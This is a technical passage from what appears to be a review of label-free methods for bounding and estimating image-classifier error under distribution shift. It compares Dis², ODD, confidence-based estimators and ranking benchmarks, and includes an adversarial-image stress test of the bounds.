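A critic that is too restricted can miss a rise in error entirely. Suppose half the patches at the old hospital are tumour and ĥ classifies every patch there correctly. At the new hospital 62.5% are tumour, but the stain gives one in five tumour patches the same logits as an ordinary healthy patch. Healthy-looking patches then make up 37.5% + 12.5% = 50%, so the logits have the same distribution at both hospitals. Any critic that uses only the logits disagrees with ĥ equally often in the two domains, so its discrepancy is zero, although the error has risen from 0 to 12.5%. A critic that uses the full features might still detect the stain and disagree with ĥ on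 those patches.

The useful range lies between these cases, but the theory does not determine where. Rosenfeld and Garg looked for it by running Dis² on 11 image benchmarks with δ = 0.01, giving the critics different amounts of information. The table shows how often the limits held and their average distance from the true error, in percentage points.

| Critic's inputs | Coverage, ordinary features | Mean absolute error | Coverage, domain-adversarial features | Mean absolute error |
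|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Logits | 98.9% | 14.9 | 75.0% | 9.5 |
| Logits, without the concentration term | 75.6% | 8.9 | 43.3% | 6.4 |

For classifiers trained without domain-adversarial methods, switching from features to logits halved the gap and barely reduced coverage. The 98.9% coverage reflects one failure in 90 cases, and setting δ to 0.001 removed that failure but added about 2 points to the average gap. The bounds held even when accuracy dropped by as much as 70 points. When Mishra and Liu repeated the experiment, they got the same coverage for features and logits in both groups. Rosenfeld and Garg describe their bound as valid "effectively 100% of the time", meaning that the share of failures stays within δ.

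The last row checks the assumption more directly because it removes the allowance for finite samples. Without that allowance, about a quarter of the limits were too low, by 7.7 points on average, and about a third were too low in the rerun. Chance explains some of these failures, because roughly half of such limits would be too low even if a critic's discrepancy exactly matched the true rise in error, and the limit for a target with 68 samples can be off by many points.

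Still, the concentration term can keep limits valid even when the assumption is false. In the tumour example with 5,000 patches per domain, the term was 4.8 points, while the measured sum typically differs from its true value by less than 1 point. If critics fell 2 points short of the true rise on every shift of this kind, the assumption would be false every time, but fewer than one limit in 1,000 would fail.

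The 90 cases are also not independent, since they reuse the same shifts with several training methods. If all the cases from one benchmark succeeded or failed together, a perfect record would amount to 11 successes in 11 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 24% at the 95% confidence level.

### Removing principal components

Rosenfeld and Garg's cruder restriction keeps only the features' top principal components, the directions along which the features vary most. They tried keeping a quarter of the components, then a sixteenth, and so on down to 1/128. As they kept fewer, a large fraction of the limits eventually became too low. They show the results in scatter plots without coverage figures, but on the one shift they follow in detail, the limit was too low only at 1/128.

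That step is severe because the networks for the BREEDS benchmarks have 512 features, so keeping 1/128 leaves four numbers for a task with 13 to 30 classes. The logits supply one number per class, and they are the combinations of features that ĥ uses to tell the classes apart. Principal components are chosen only for their high variance, which is probably why they are a worse way to simplify the critic.

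The validity score is meant to show, without labels, when the critic has become too simple. The score is lower when the critic's agreement with ĥ on the source climbs unevenly. A linear critic that uses all the features can copy ĥ exactly, because ĥ's last layer is also linear, so it reaches high agreement quickly. A critic that uses only a few components may be unable to copy ĥ well, and has to trade agreement on the source against disagreement on the target from the start.

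As scores fell, the limits became tighter and eventually false. An analyst could therefore compute Dis² for several numbers of components and keep only the limits whose score exceeds some threshold. This table shows the results.

| Limits kept | Mean absolute error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, no score | 15 points | 99% |
| Score above 0.95 | 14 points | 96% |
| Score above 0.9 | 13 points | 88% |
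| Score above 0.8 | 10 points | 73% |

The strictest threshold makes the average one point better but failures about four times as common, which is not worth it for someone who wants a safe limit. The lower thresholds suit someone who wants an estimate and can tolerate it being too optimistic a quarter of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the score on the same benchmarks where they had noticed the pattern, so it may do worse elsewhere.

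A high score is also limited evidence because it depends only on agreement with ĥ on the source. A critic can quickly learn to copy ĥ there and still lack the information needed to disagree with ĥ where ĥ is wrong on the target.

### Features trained to hide the domain

Coverage with logits fell to 75% when the features came from domain-adversarial training. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this because any critic can serve as a domain classifier if we guess "target" wherever it disagrees with ĥ. The guess is right on a share ε_T(ĥ, h') of the target inputs and 1 − ε_S(ĥ, h') of the source inputs, so its accuracy on an even mix is the average of the two:

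(ε_T(ĥ, h') + 1 − ε_S(ĥ, h')) / 2 = (1 + Δ(ĥ, h')) / 2

Training that prevents domain classifiers from telling the two distributions apart therefore also ensures that no critic has a large discrepancy. It does not limit how much the true error can rise, because the true labelling depends on the whole image and can use details that the features no longer contain.

When the limits in this group failed, they were too low by 4.8 points on average. With the full features, none failed, although the average gap was 9 points smaller than for ordinary training. Both findings make sense if the training weakened the critics but left enough differences between the domains that a critic with hundreds of features could still use them.

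Some of the failures came from how the critic was trained. The loss that Marchant and colleagues propose more than halved the number of failures with the same features and true labels. Where the new bound held and the old one had failed, a linear critic with a large enough discrepancy existed, but training with the original loss had not found it.

### Testing the assumption once labels arrive

Anyone who later obtains target labels can check the assumption for that shift. Rosenfeld and Garg prove that if

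ε_T̂(ĥ) ≤ ε_Ŝ(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h') − √(2(n_S + n_T)·log(1/δ) / (n_S·n_T))

then the assumption must be true, with a probability of at most δ that unlucky samples produced a false confirmation. The proof runs the argument for the bound in reverse. The margin is wider than the concentration term because the target error is now a measurement too. Each target sample contributes both an error and a disagreement, which doubles its range.

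In the tumour example, the source error was 0.08 and the critic's discrepancy was 0.27, which add up to 0.35. With 5,000 patches per domain and δ = 10⁻⁶, the margin is 0.105, so the test confirms the assumption if ĥ is wrong on at most 24.5% of the new patches. With only 500 new patches, the margin is 0.247, and the error would have to be about 10% or less.

Rosenfeld and Garg applied the test with δ = 10⁻⁶ to classifiers trained without domain-adversarial methods. They left out shifts with fewer than 500 target samples, which made up just over 20% of the total. Among the rest, the test confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases for critics on the full features and in 25.7% for critics on the logits.

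Picking the critic with the largest measured discrepancy makes confirmation slightly too easy, because chance can inflate the largest of several measurements. When δ is one in a million, this hardly matters, even with dozens of critics.

The remaining cases are not evidence against the assumption. If the tumour classifier's true error is 33%, it has risen by 25 points, which is less than the critic's discrepancy of 27 points, so the assumption is true. But the measured error would be near 33%, well above 24.5%, so the test could not confirm the assumption. With enough samples, the margin would be small enough for the test to succeed.

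For the same reason, the test is most likely to succeed where the limit is loosest. Critics on the full features pass more often largely because their limits are much further above the true error. The successful tests do confirm the assumption, but they provide the least evidence about tight limits, where a small failure of the assumption would matter.

Rosenfeld and Garg state that the only rigorous way to refute the assumption is to show that limits fail on significantly more than a share δ of shifts, which they did not observe. This seems too strict, because the inequality can also be applied in the other direction to a single shift. They imply this when they add that enough samples could settle any case either way. In the tumour example, a measured error above 0.35 + 0.105 = 45.5% would refute the assumption with the same confidence, while an error between 24.5% and 45.5% would leave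 the question open.

### Target images altered to break the bound

The argument that nobody chose the true labelling to make ĥ err is of little use for a target whose inputs somebody chose for that purpose. Marchant and colleagues built such targets using the ordinarily trained classifiers and the 17 pairs of source and target on which they had compared the three losses. In each pair they altered 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its full range, which people would hardly notice.

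The attack ran for 20 rounds, with two steps in each:

1. Alter the held-out target images so that ĥ moves towards the critic's predictions and away from the correct labels.
2. Alter the target images used to train the critic in the same way, then train the critic for five more passes.

The first step raises the true error while keeping disagreement with the critic low, so the bound does not rise with the error. The attacker needs the correct labels and access to ĥ's internal calculations.

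The loss that Marchant and colleagues propose gave the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases without any attack, and in all cases with half the images altered. The Dis² loss usually came second and Detectron's loss last. The next table shows how many limits were below the true error, based on the published figures for the 17 pairs.

| Target images altered | Detectron's loss | Dis² loss | Proposed loss |
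|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | at least 12 | at least 9 | at least 4 |

Marchant and colleagues write that their loss had the fewest failures at every level of attack, but according to the figures for unaltered images, it failed once and Dis² did not fail.

The bound failed on an altered version of CIFAR-10.1, the set of new photos that resemble CIFAR-10. With half the photos altered, the true error rose from 9% to 36%, while the Dis² bound rose only from 19% to 20%. The bound from the proposed loss was also below the true error, at 28.5%.

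The proposed loss held up better than the others even though the attack was computed against it. This is partly because its limits were already high. On 7 of the 17 pairs, the limit was 100% before the attack, so the error could not exceed it.

An attack like this is far-fetched for tissue slides but normal for spam, fraud or malware, where the people who produce the inputs gain when the classifier is wrong. The assumption depends on both the true labelling and the target distribution. In these fields, those people choose the target distribution to make ĥ err, although the true labelling is still not chosen for that purpose.

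### Failures above the promised rate

If the assumption always holds and there is no attack, the bound should fail on at most a fraction δ of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg plotted the observed failure rate for values of δ up to 0.2, and it never exceeded δ. When Marchant and colleagues reran the experiment, the bounds from both losses failed at a rate above δ when δ was small.

This pattern would appear if the assumption were false for a few shifts. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit in the tumour example by only about a point, so the limit is still too low when the critic falls well short of the true rise. As the promised failure rate approaches zero, the observed rate therefore levels off above it.

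The two findings may be compatible. The rerun includes domain-adversarial classifiers, which account for many of the known failures and which Rosenfeld and Garg left out of their plot. When Mishra and Liu also left these classifiers out, Dis² stayed within the promised rate.

### Reasons to doubt it on a new shift

Before she has any target labels, an analyst can look for circumstances in which the arguments for the assumption lose their force:

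- The training of ĥ penalised features that distinguish the domains.
- Someone who benefits from ĥ's mistakes has influence over the target inputs.
- A fault or a new procedure has erased information, so that inputs with different correct labels now have the same features.
- The critic is slow to reach high agreement with ĥ on the source, which suggests that its class is too small.
- The critic's discrepancy varies a lot between random starts or training losses, so a better critic may exist.

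None of these proves that the limit is false, and the limit can be false without any of them.

A small labelled sample gives better evidence. Suppose the analyst has 100 randomly chosen patches from the new hospital labelled, and ĥ is wrong on 55. If the true error were within the limit of 40%, the chance of 55 or more errors would be less than 1 in 500, so the assumption has very probably failed. If ĥ is wrong on 30, she can't tell whether the assumption holds. The true error could be anywhere from about 21% to 40%, a rise of 13 to 32 points, and the critic's discrepancy of 27 points lies inside that range.

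Those labels also give her a rough direct estimate of the error, so she no longer depends on the limit at this hospital. But a failure at this hospital would still be a reason to distrust the limit for the same network at the next one.

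## A safe bound or a close estimate: what the benchmarks show

Rosenfeld and Garg tested Dis² on a collection of benchmark shifts with hidden target labels. Mishra and Liu later used the same collection to compare Dis², ODD and four confidence methods.

### The shared test bed

Each case pairs a trained classifier with a target domain, and the targets differ from their sources in several ways:

| Dataset | Source | Targets |
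|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original photos | newly collected photos; added frost, pixelation or colour saturation |
| CIFAR-100 | original photos | added fog, motion blur, spatter or changed contrast |
| Four BREEDS datasets | some subtypes of each class | new photos of those subtypes; other subtypes; new photos of other subtypes |
| FMoW satellite images | 2002–13 | 2013–16; 2016–18 |
| OfficeHome | product photos | art; clip art; everyday photos |
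| DomainNet | photos | paintings; sketches; clip art |
| VisDA | computer-generated images | two sets of real images |

For each of these 30 shifts, Rosenfeld and Garg trained classifiers in five ways. Two were domain-adversarial (DANN and CDAN). The other three were ordinary training on source labels; FixMatch, which also learns from the network's own confident predictions on target images; and BN-adapt, which recomputes the network's internal normalisation on target images. This gives 90 cases without domain-adversarial features and 60 with them. The classifier learned from source data alone, as in the hospital example, in only 30 of the 90, and the main results do not separate these from the rest.

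Rosenfeld and Garg also list Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark, with two new hospitals as targets. But their published coverage figures fit 90 cases, the total without Camelyon17, and Mishra and Liu do not list it. The averages below therefore probably include no tissue images.

The networks tested are ResNets and a DenseNet, designs from 2016 and 2017. The benchmarks don't include language models or generated text, where even counting disagreements is difficult because two answers can differ in wording and both be right. Mishra and Liu leave that extension to future work. The smallest targets have 68 images, so the results don't show how the methods perform on batches of ten or twenty, which alarms such as Detectron can handle.

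### Six methods on the same shifts

The next table gives Mishra and Liu's results for features trained without domain-adversarial methods. Errors and overestimates are in percentage points. Both bounds use δ = 0.01 and whichever of 30 critics had the largest discrepancy.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average overestimation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.9 | 9.9% | 11.9 |
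| DoC | 10.5 | 16.5% | 12.3 |
| ATC | 6.6 | 28.6% | 8.2 |
| COT | 7.0 | 25.3% | 8.6 |
| Dis², full features | 28.4 | 100% | none |
| Dis², logits | 15.3 | 98.9% | 1.7 |
| Dis², logits, no concentration term | 10.0 | 68.1% | 7.8 |
| ODD, full features | 25.4 | 98.9% | 3.1 |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 | 93.4% | 2.9 |
| ODD, logits, no concentration term | 9.4 | 49.5% | 8.0 |

ATC is the closest on average, but it underestimated the error in 71% of cases. A method that erred equally often in both directions would have a coverage of about 50%, so all four confidence methods tend to underestimate error. Rosenfeld and Garg found that this bias grows with the true error, so these methods are least reliable for the classifiers with the highest error.

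Dropping the concentration term brings both Dis² and ODD closer to the true error, but they then fall below it much more often. For Dis², 28 of the 91 bounds held only because of this term, and for ODD, 40 did. Without it, ODD is too low about as often as it is too high, which is reasonable for an estimate, but ATC and COT are still closer to the true error.

### What ODD gains and what it gives up

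With logits, ODD cuts the average error of Dis² from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but coverage falls from 98.9% to 93.4%, although the theorem allows only 1% of limits to fail. Mishra and Liu say ODD marginally exceeds the permitted failure rate for a small range of δ. At δ = 0.01, 6 failures in 91 is more than six times the permitted rate. If the cases were independent and the true failure rate were 1%, at least that many failures would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tries. The cases are not independent, but ODD's assumptions probably still failed on some of these shifts.

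Mishra and Liu used a paired t-test to compare the gap between the true accuracy and each method's lower limit. The gap was smaller for ODD, with t = −5.62 (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷) over all predictions and t = −5.47 (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷) over those where both limits held. The test treats related cases as independent, so the p-values are too small, but the difference is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The test does not measure how often each limit holds.

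The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. The text reports 94 predictions, 89 of them valid under both methods, but the fractions in the table fit 91 cases, with 90 valid bounds for Dis² and 85 for ODD. Thirty image shifts with three training methods make 90 cases, and the 91st may be the evaluation on toxic comments. The p-values fit the counts in the text, so the significance test probably used a slightly different set of predictions from the table.

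Mishra and Liu also split the results by which bound failed. The case counts in this table follow from the coverage figures, and the other columns give the average distance, in points, from the true error.

| Outcome | Cases | Dis² | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits held | 84 | 16.1 | 12.3 |
| Only the Dis² limit held | 6 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Only the ODD limit held | 1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

(The earlier table puts ODD's average failure at 2.9 points, not 2.5, so the two may also come from different runs.)

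Where ODD failed, the Dis² limit was only 5.4 points above the true error, and ODD lowered it by 7.9 points, compared with an average of 3.8 points where both limits held. So ODD made its largest cuts where the Dis² limit was closest to the true error. An unusually large gap between the two limits might therefore be a reason to trust the higher one, but six cases are too few to establish this.

The evidence that ODD is less safe than Dis² is weak. Only ODD failed in six cases, and only Dis² failed in one. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

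With domain-adversarial features, which weaken the critic, ODD's estimates were off by 7.4 points on average, less than those of Dis² (8.8) and all four confidence methods. But both bounds failed on about a quarter of these shifts, and when they failed, ODD missed by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 5.0 for Dis².

### Making the other estimates more cautious

The comparison is a little unfair to the confidence methods, because nobody designed them to be safe. If ATC usually underestimates the error by several points, an analyst could add a margin. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by setting aside one dataset at a time. They used the remaining datasets to find the constant they had to add to a method's predicted error to reach a chosen coverage, then applied it to the held-out dataset. Multiplying the predictions by a constant instead gave larger errors for both ATC and COT.

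| Method | Coverage aimed for | Coverage reached | Mean absolute error | Average overestimation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC plus a margin | 90% | 90.0% | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| ATC plus a margin | 95% | 94.4% | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| ATC plus a margin | 99% | 97.8% | 30.9 | 12.7 |
| COT plus a margin | 90% | 87.8% | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| COT plus a margin | 95% | 94.4% | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| COT plus a margin | 99% | 95.6% | 23.2 | 4.8 |
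| Dis², unadjusted | 99% | 98.9% | 15.0 | 0.1 |

Rosenfeld and Garg conclude that the adjusted methods end up with larger errors than Dis². For ATC and COT, their figures support this only at the 99% target. At 90% coverage, either method with a margin added gives a closer estimate than Dis², and at 95% COT is still slightly closer.

Dis² has a large advantage at 99%. A margin meant to cover 99% of roughly 80 cases must cover almost all of them, so the worst shifts determine its size and it makes every other prediction looser. Even with such a margin, neither ATC nor COT reached 99% on the held-out datasets. Dis² came close to 99% with half of ATC's error, and it failed only once, by a tiny amount.

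The concentration term in Dis² also worked better than a learned constant. When Rosenfeld and Garg replaced the term with such a constant, the average error rose from 15.0 to 19.7 points at the same 98.9% coverage. Unlike a constant, the concentration term is large only where samples are small.

Mishra and Liu did not repeat this test for ODD. It would have been a hard test, because ODD's error of 11.9 points and coverage of 93.4% are close to what ATC achieves with a margin aimed at 90%, and their coverage differs by about three cases. However, ODD's failures were smaller, and it needs no labelled data from other shifts. To learn a margin for ATC, a hospital would need labelled results from many other hospitals and would have to assume that it resembles them.

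Rosenfeld and Garg add that a learned margin would still fail with more data, because some shifts do not suit the underlying method. More data would fix the failures of Dis², but only where the assumption about the critic holds.

### Newer estimates are closer, but still come without limits

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that aim for a close estimate, on many of the same datasets. Its own method, FRAP, uses a CLIP model alongside ĥ. FRAP rescales CLIP's probabilities until they are about as confident as ĥ's, then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. It scores each target image by how well ĥ's probabilities match this average. As in ATC, a cutoff chosen on labelled source images turns the scores into an error rate.

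Over 18 groups of shifts, FRAP's mean absolute error was 6.5 points, against 6.7 for COTT, 7.7 for COT and 8.5 for ATC. Results varied widely between groups. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, FRAP was off by 2.1 points and every earlier method by at least 7. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and DoC by 2.0.

CLIP's predictions may matter less than they seem to. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. They interpret this as robustness to a bad second model, but it also suggests that much of the accuracy of FRAP's estimates comes from the cutoff and ĥ's own probabilities. They do not report coverage, so it is unclear how often FRAP would mislead someone who needs a safe limit.

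### Ranking classifiers instead of scoring them

A hospital choosing between classifiers only needs a method that ranks them correctly by accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten label-free methods do this, using 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets, two of them text. It excluded methods that require training further models, so it did not cover Dis² or ODD. For each dataset, it computed the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

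Four methods stood out. Agreement-on-the-line was effective on 20 datasets, ATC on 19, COTT on 18, and neighbourhood invariance on 15 of the 27 image datasets. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's prediction stays the same after a slight change to the image. DoC was effective on only 5 datasets and COT on only 7.

The type of shift mattered at least as much as the method. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 photos with artificial corruptions, but none was effective on iWildCam, which has wildlife photos from new camera locations. Earlier studies used artificial corruptions most, which made the problem look easier than it is.

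The worst results came from targets that break a misleading pattern in the training data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, most blond people in the training images are women. The target consists only of blond men, whom the models confidently label as not blond. No method was effective there, and COT's rank correlation was −0.92, meaning it ranked the models in almost exactly reverse order. This single-class target violates COT's assumption that the mix of classes stays the same, but that is not the whole explanation. When Yu and colleagues tested one class at a time on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, five methods that do not rely on the class mix still ranked the models fairly well. The image test bed for Dis² and ODD includes no shift designed around such a misleading pattern.

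On Camelyon17, agreement had a rank correlation of −0.64, ATC had 0.30 and COT had 0.80. A hospital that picked its tumour classifier by agreement would therefore tend to pick a bad one, even though agreement was the most widely effective method in the benchmark.

The choice of candidate models also affects the result. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ImageNet-style photos, Deng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 for the nuclear norm. Yu and colleagues found only 0.26 with a different collection of 109 models. ATC scored 0.99 in both studies. In the second study, the four methods that use each model's measured source accuracy all scored above 0.95. Source accuracy probably ranks the models well on a shift this mild, and a method that doesn't use it has to compare raw probabilities from networks that differ in their typical confidence.

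Yu and colleagues also checked whether agreement needs calibrated models, as the proof behind GDE does. Calibration was much worse on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and RxRx1 (cell images) than on ordinary ImageNet photos. Agreement still ranked the models well, with correlations of 0.93 on ImageNet-R and 0.98 on RxRx1, which had the worse calibration of the two. This is consistent with Kirsch and Gal's warning about GDE, because poor calibration can make the estimate of each model's error inaccurate while leaving the models in the right order.

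### Which measure suits which decision

Even rank correlation can mislead someone choosing one classifier from many, because it counts the order of the bad candidates as much as the order of the good ones. How well a method ranks the top candidates matters more for that choice. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos that fooled an earlier network, one method in ODP-Bench had an overall correlation of only 0.42, but 82% of the models it placed in the top tenth belonged there, and among those its correlation was 0.93.

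Mean absolute error suits decisions where overestimates and underestimates do about equal harm, such as budgeting for labels or retraining. Coverage and the size of the failures matter more when deciding whether to deploy a classifier. Suppose a hospital accepts an error of at most 20%. With the average gaps in the first results table, a classifier with a true error of 7% on patches would get a limit of about 22% from Dis² and be rejected, and a limit of about 19% from ODD and be accepted. But when ATC underestimates the error, it does so by about 8 points, so it could give an estimate of 19% for a classifier with a true error of 27%, which the hospital would then accept.

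The same table can be used to estimate roughly when each method is worth using. Suppose the penalty is 1 for every point of overestimated error and k for every point of underestimated error. ATC then has the lowest average penalty if k is below about 2, ODD if k is between 2 and about 20, and Dis² if k is higher. The upper threshold is very uncertain because it depends on six failures of ODD and one failure of Dis².
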